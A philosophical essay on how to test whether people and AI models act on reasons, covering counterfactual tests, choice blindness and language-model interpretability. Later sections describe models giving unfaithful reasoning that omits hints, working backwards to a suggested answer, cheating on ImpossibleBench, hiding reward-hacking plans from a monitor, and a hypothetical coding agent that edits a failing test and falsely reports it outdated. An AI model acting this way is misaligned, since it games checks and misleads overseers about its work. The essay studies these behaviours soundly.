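If an agent uses a model, errors in the model must be able to cause the agent to make mistakes. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. If they instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, they can recover that model even if it is false, but this already assumes that the agent has a model.

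We can get better evidence by changing a single fact and seeing how many of the agent's choices change. If the door began to open less often, someone would have to rewrite every entry in the robot's table that depends on it. The commuter who hears that the bridge is closed leaves early, tells a visitor to come another way and asks a courier to deliver tomorrow. If he had only a separate habit for each of these tasks, he would have to learn about the closure separately for each one.

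## How to judge whether a system acts on reasons it holds

Seeing the commuter change all three plans is better evidence that the closed bridge was his reason than only seeing him leave early. People who disagree about what reasons are can often agree about such evidence. An investigator can take the supposed reason away, give the system new information, look for effects of the same reason in unrelated tasks, or ask the system why it acted and compare its answer with the cause. These tests can give different results. A thermostat passes the first because it stops heating when the room is no longer cold, though few people think it has reasons. People who do have reasons often describe them wrongly, and so fail the last.

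### Taking the reason away

If the driver slowed because the road was wet, the driver would normally have kept going at the same speed on a dry road. Defenders of common-sense psychology accept this test. Dreyfus can accept it too, because on his view a dry bend doesn't call for slowing, so the test can't decide between them. It shows that the behaviour depends on the wet road, but not whether the driver took the wetness into account.

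The test can also point to the wrong cause. Suppose the driver slowed for the wet road, but would have slowed for the parked police car if the road had been dry. Drying the road would make no difference, even though the driver acted on the wetness. The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, but only because they copy a neighbour who listens to the forecast. Without the forecast they would leave the umbrella at home, even though they have never heard a forecast themselves.

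Researchers can remove information from inside an artificial network. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how this works for *language models*, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers first train a *probe*, a small program like the one that read future moves from Leela's network, to tell from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. So they erase that information, leave the rest intact, and check whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

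They can also study mistakes this way. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from its activity. If correcting the activity also corrects the verb, a false inner state probably caused the error. Millière and Buckner add that we still need a theory of why this state is supposed to indicate grammatical number. They look for one in the model's training, much as teleosemantic theories appeal to evolution.

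*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes of the network's internal activity could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activity for one square, the network's next moves were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that a representation of the board guided the moves. But the network had learned only to make legal moves, so the experiment gives no reason to think it moved in order to win.

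### Giving it new information

A rat that stops pressing a lever after its pellets have made it ill does so without any new practice at the lever. The same kind of test works for people. An experimenter can tell the driver that a crew has cleaned the diesel off the ramp, then record where the driver brakes on the next approach. A driver who acted on the belief about diesel should return to the usual braking point at once, while a trained response should continue until its results weaken it.

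Defenders of common-sense psychology rely on this test more than any other. Dreyfus and the radical enactivists can also accept its results and explain them the same way they would explain the effect of the radio report.

A quick change in behaviour doesn't always show that a belief has changed. Drivers stop at once when a light turns red, but this may be because long practice has linked the signal to braking. A test therefore has to use information that the system has no ready response to. A slow change can also mislead, since a driver who hears that the diesel has run out may delay reacting because they don't trust the report.

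The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that someone has a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. This might suggest that language models have no beliefs, because training fixes the strengths of a model's connections, and these stay the same while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adapt to what it reads during a conversation, although it doesn't keep what it learned for the next one.

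*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models read about the subject or debated it with another model, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted to match.

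The models may have found reasons in what they read, or they may just have produced more text like it. To tell which, an experimenter could give a model irrelevant material that is just as long and forceful. If a system acts on reasons, one relevant sentence should influence it more than pages of irrelevant ones. Many language models do badly by this standard, since a small change in the wording of a question can change their answer.

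People also sometimes act on things they don't believe. A climber may think a rope is probably fine but treat it as unsafe because a mistake would kill her. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this *acceptance*. Friedman and Duede point out that belief should follow the evidence, whereas acceptance also varies with the stakes. To tell them apart, an investigator therefore has to change the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish the two states, since both would affect what the model goes on to do.

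### Looking for the same reason in unrelated tasks

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that has learned to avoid a food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The person may avoid the food too, but may also warn a guest about it or serve it to an enemy. Evans said that a belief is "at the service of many distinct projects". He later proposed the *generality constraint*, which requires that anyone who can think that the soup is poisonous, and can think about bread and about being cold, can also think that the bread is poisonous and that the soup is cold.

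Stephen Stich had made a similar distinction in 1978, arguing that beliefs combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones, while many states that guide perception and speech are *inferentially isolated*. Suppose the part of your mind that processes language stores a certain grammatical rule, and you read that if this rule holds, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. You won't conclude that he is, because the stored rule is not available to your reasoning. The driver's sense of speed may be isolated in the same way.

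People don't always pass Evans's test. Someone who spells "dreamt" correctly every time may say no when asked whether any English word ends in "mt". Friedman and Duede mention the view that beliefs are *fragmented*, so that different situations make different ones available. On that view, failing a second task doesn't show that a person lacked the belief in the first. Hurley, who accepted that animals can have reasons that hold in only one setting, would agree. McDowell requires that an agent be able to question its reasons, so he would want at least as much generality as Evans.

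Passing a test can also mislead, because a system may have learned each task separately. This is a serious problem with language models, which have trained on so much text that we can rarely be sure an ordinary task is new to them. But tests do sometimes expose a gap. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Yet models can easily reverse such a fact when it appears in the conversation. The same model may therefore hold one fact in an isolated form and another in a form it can use more freely, so we have to test each fact separately.

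Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed standards for finding beliefs inside a model. The candidate states should generally be true, fit together, work the same way across topics and guide what the model writes. In their own tests, probes that could tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so the probes had not been detecting whether the model took a statement to be true. Later researchers found more general signs of truth in larger models, and could change how a model treated a statement by altering them. Friedman and Duede still worry that "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same sentences, so a probe meant to detect one could easily be detecting the other.

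### What people say about their own reasons

People can also tell us why they acted, but in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such reports are often guesses. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

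Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a situation described tended to explain people's behaviour the same way those people did. They inferred that both groups were relying on shared theories about why people do things. But this agreement is weak evidence that people are guessing at their own reasons. Someone who drinks because she is thirsty can correctly explain why she drank, and an onlooker would give the same explanation.

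Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a more specific objection in 2014. The shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, and may have kept switching to the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, position affected their choice only through the order of these comparisons, and they could honestly deny preferring a pair because it was on the right. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued that people report better on what they are attending to at the moment than on why they did something earlier, which is what the shoppers had to report.

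In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way around the doubt about causes. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

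People noticed only about 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The rest usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

That man's explanation can't have been correct, so people can sincerely give reasons that were never theirs. It is less clear that they also invent their explanations when nobody has swapped the photograph. The researchers found that explanations given with and without a swap differed little in emotion, detail or certainty, but a remembered reason could easily sound like an invented one.

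A 2012 study by the same group counts against the explanation that people just didn't care which stranger they had preferred. The researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and 69 per cent of 160 people accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but had an expert interviewer help people describe how they had chosen. These people detected 80 per cent of the swaps, so people apparently can recall more about their choices than they usually do.

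### Why a false report doesn't show that there was no reason

Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand stockings because they felt smoother. The order in which she compared them may have caused her to believe they were smoother, but that belief may still have been her reason for choosing them. In that case, the order is an explanatory reason and the supposed smoothness is her motivating reason. She may be right about why she chose the stockings even though she is mistaken about their smoothness and doesn't know what caused her belief.

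Sometimes a report gets the motivating reason wrong. A manager says she rejected a candidate for his lack of experience, when she was afraid he would outshine her. Her report is false because she had a different reason. Similarly, in the experiment with faces, the man chose before anyone swapped the photograph. He may have chosen the first woman because he liked her smile, and his later explanation about earrings would not change that reason.

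A report depends on memory and inference after the action, and these can fail even when a belief and a desire guided it. A true report can also be a lucky guess. It is therefore best to treat a report as a hypothesis and test it in other ways. For instance, if someone says they chose the pair on the right because it was smoother, we can put a smoother pair on the left and see whether they choose it. This approach should suit most positions in the dispute, since Dreyfus distrusts experts' reports, and Arruda and Povinelli require only that agents be able to give reasons, not that they always give the right ones.

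### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model has learned from many human explanations and can produce a plausible one for almost any answer, so when it gives a good reason, that is very weak evidence that it acted on that reason. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this with an experiment similar to the one with stockings. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for their choice. The researchers read 426 explanations of such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson, they could ask the same model the same questions without the pattern, so there was little doubt that the pattern had changed the answers.

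Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning could at least be a cause of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, and often included an elaborate argument for the answer.

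The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

A model can use a simple hint to reach an answer and then write a justification that doesn't mention the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. When they repeated experiments with hints that took several steps to work out, the models had to write those steps down, where a reader could see them.

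Even if a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not work by giving it reasons. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models did better after training on reasoning that was invalid or even nonsensical. Researchers therefore have to check whether a model uses what each line says to write the next, as a person does when solving a sum on paper. One way is to change a line and see whether the answer changes with it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

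### A planned rhyme and a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal activity of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified interpretable features in this activity, such as one for the word "rabbit", and traced how these features affected each other and the output. They estimated that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

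One task was to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. The model normally wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The features for the final word therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

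The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether states like these could be intentions. According to Friedman and Duede, he thinks they can be about something that comes later and leave open how to bring it about, but lack the commitment of a human intention, because a rejected ending can go on influencing the line. Friedman and Duede are less sure that this is a difference, since people who have settled on a picnic may still pack clothes that would do for a museum, in case it rains. Their objection is fair, so we need to see how the state behaves when plans go wrong, not just in a single couplet.

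The same researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrongly said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But it had still worked out the answer from the two numbers, and its mistake was about how it did so, not why it answered 95. Drivers can likewise know why they slowed down without knowing which muscles they used.

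The result was more damaging when the researchers asked for a harder calculation, with a cosine that the model couldn't work out, and added that they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote down a value for the cosine and multiplied it to get 4. Inside the network, the suggested answer had helped determine that value, so the model had worked backwards. The written steps in this case misrepresented what supported the answer, because they presented the cosine value as evidence for 4 when it had been partly derived from 4.

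### Whether language models have beliefs to act on

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour explained by next-word prediction may also be explained by beliefs, so these tests can be worthwhile even though some people think next-word prediction makes them pointless. Similarly, a neuroscientist can explain a person's movement by the firing of neurons without showing that the person had no reason for it. Predicting the next word can also involve reasoning, as when the text is an argument and the next word is its conclusion. And we can't work out which problems a model will solve from the fact that it predicts words, whereas the claim that it understands other people's beliefs leads to predictions we can test.

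Grzankowski and colleagues are also wary of arguments from isolated failures. Some models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks of several letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Others, asked about a surgeon who can't operate on "my son", gave the answer to a well-known riddle even when the question had been changed and that answer no longer fitted. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though the ark was Noah's.

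This defence works only if there is independent evidence for the excuse. For example, we know that models receive text in chunks, so we can predict which spelling questions they will get wrong. But if someone explains away every failure afterwards, the claim that a model has beliefs no longer predicts anything. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only the modest view that we may provisionally attribute beliefs and desires to language models but should be much more careful about consciousness. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, similarly treats belief as a "shallow" concept that depends little on how a system is built, and suggests that models may have belief-like states to some degree.

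Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but leave it open whether they have beliefs and desires. For that, a model would also need stable dispositions to act. They think perhaps the most serious reason to doubt that models have such dispositions is that their answers vary with the wording of a prompt. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poem another is writing. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

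Both replies could save the attribution too easily. If every change of behaviour creates a new agent, no agent is ever unstable. Similarly, almost any answer could be an attempt to please. The replies become testable if someone says beforehand what must stay the same. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess should keep trying to win if the user describes the board in different words.

*Coding agents*, language models that can read and edit files and run programs, offer more to test. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents break a large task into parts, write a plan and revise it when something fails, but also give three reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, the agents start each session without memories, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions rather than a coherent set of desires. The first two don't seem decisive. An employee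 can have a reason for doing what her boss asked, and H.M. could trace a star because Milner had asked him to, even though he would not remember it the next day. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because a goal that disappears when someone rephrases a sentence explains little of what the agent does.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect that looking inside models will help most with these questions. Friedman and Duede think researchers should start from behaviour, because nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They recommend *severe tests*, which a system without the ability in question would almost certainly fail, and they would vary the instructions, the wording, the tools and what the model has already read. They also warn that a result in one setting may not hold in another. Behaviour seems the right place to start, but it can't always settle the question. The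 surest evidence that the model had worked backwards from the number 4, for example, came from inside the network.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects attributing agency to language models at all. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Keshet says this randomness doesn't make the output a choice. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent's states must have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to us. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. Language models, in his view, meet neither condition.

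Keshet is right about randomness, but this settles less than his title suggests. A user can set the program to pick the most probable word every time. And someone who draws lots between two good restaurants had reasons for leaving out the bad ones, so we still have to ask why the model made some words probable and others not. Keshet answers that statistical patterns did this, not reasons, which again raises the question of whether the two explanations compete. His more fundamental claim is that no functional organisation is enough for meaning, so no result of these tests could count for or against it. His conclusion also concerns responsibility, which requires more than acting for a reason.

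Enactivists have a different objection. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its standards of success are its own. Like autopoietic enactivists, they trace a living thing's standards to its need to keep itself alive. They say language models imitate human text and depend on outside signals of success. Rafiee and Sutton do not discuss reasons directly, but anyone who thinks reasons depend on a creature's own needs could use their argument.

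The first half of this objection is weaker for a coding agent, which can run its program, see that it fails and try again. Programmers also depend on running their code to find mistakes. The second half is harder to answer. The employee who does what her boss asks has purposes of her own that make the job worth doing, and it is not obvious that a coding agent has anything comparable. This suggests that the agent lacks certain deep reasons, such as a reason for having a job at all, but it could still have a reason for editing one file rather than another.

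### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to repair its delivery-charge code. The software has automatic tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. One test fails because the code charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The agent edits the test to expect the charge and leaves the code unchanged. All the tests now pass, and the agent reports that the test that had failed was out of date.

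Perhaps it was, and the agent edited it for that reason. Perhaps the agent wanted the user's approval and chose the easiest way to get it, which would also be a reason, though a bad one. Or perhaps training rewarded whatever made failing tests pass, and a failing test now triggers such edits regardless of what they achieve. The table shows what to expect under each explanation if we change the situation.

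| Change | Failing tests trigger the edit | The agent takes the test to be out of date | The agent is after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's written rules clearly say that delivery is free from £50 | Edits the test | Repairs the code | Edits the test if that is easier and nobody will notice |
| Reviewers will use their own copy of the tests | Edits the test | Edits the test and tells the reviewers that their copy is wrong | Repairs the code |
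| The agent has to write the delivery page for customers | No prediction | Writes that orders of £50 pay for delivery | Writes whatever the user seems to want |
| The agent has to make a financial report balance, with no tests involved | No prediction | No prediction | Alters the report's checks if nobody will notice |

The written rules take away the reason the agent gave. If it goes on editing the test, its report was probably false, though it might have overlooked the rules, so we should make sure it has read them. The reviewers' copy is new information, and how we phrase it matters. An agent may have learned in training to stop when it reads "do not edit the tests", and would then stop without considering anything else. If we tell the agent only that the reviewers keep their own copy, it has to work out that editing the test will no longer help.

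We can use the delivery page and the financial report to check whether the same reason guides unrelated tasks. An agent that believes the test is out of date should write the page to match that belief, even though no test is involved. An agent that wants approval should find other shortcuts when there are no tests to edit. If the agent does neither, we have less evidence that it holds either reason, although someone who accepts Hurley's view could still say that it has a reason that guides it only in programming.

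Researchers have already done parts of this. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions could reduce such cheating sharply. The cheating was therefore not a fixed reflex, but training is likely to have covered cues such as an instruction not to cheat.

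The agent's written reasoning may help, provided that nobody has trained the agent to make it look good. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training wrote in its reasoning that it would get round the tests instead of solving the problem. Another model detected 95 per cent of cases of two common kinds of cheating when it read this reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and the final answer. The researchers then penalised the first model for writing such plans. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote that it planned to.

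In the shop's case, we can't rely on the agent's explanation that the test was out of date, even if it sounds sensible. The shop's remedy depends on what caused the edit. If the agent acted on a mistaken belief about the rules, showing it the correct rules should be enough to make it repair the code. If failing tests trigger the edit, the shop will have to stop the agent from changing the test files or have someone retrain it.
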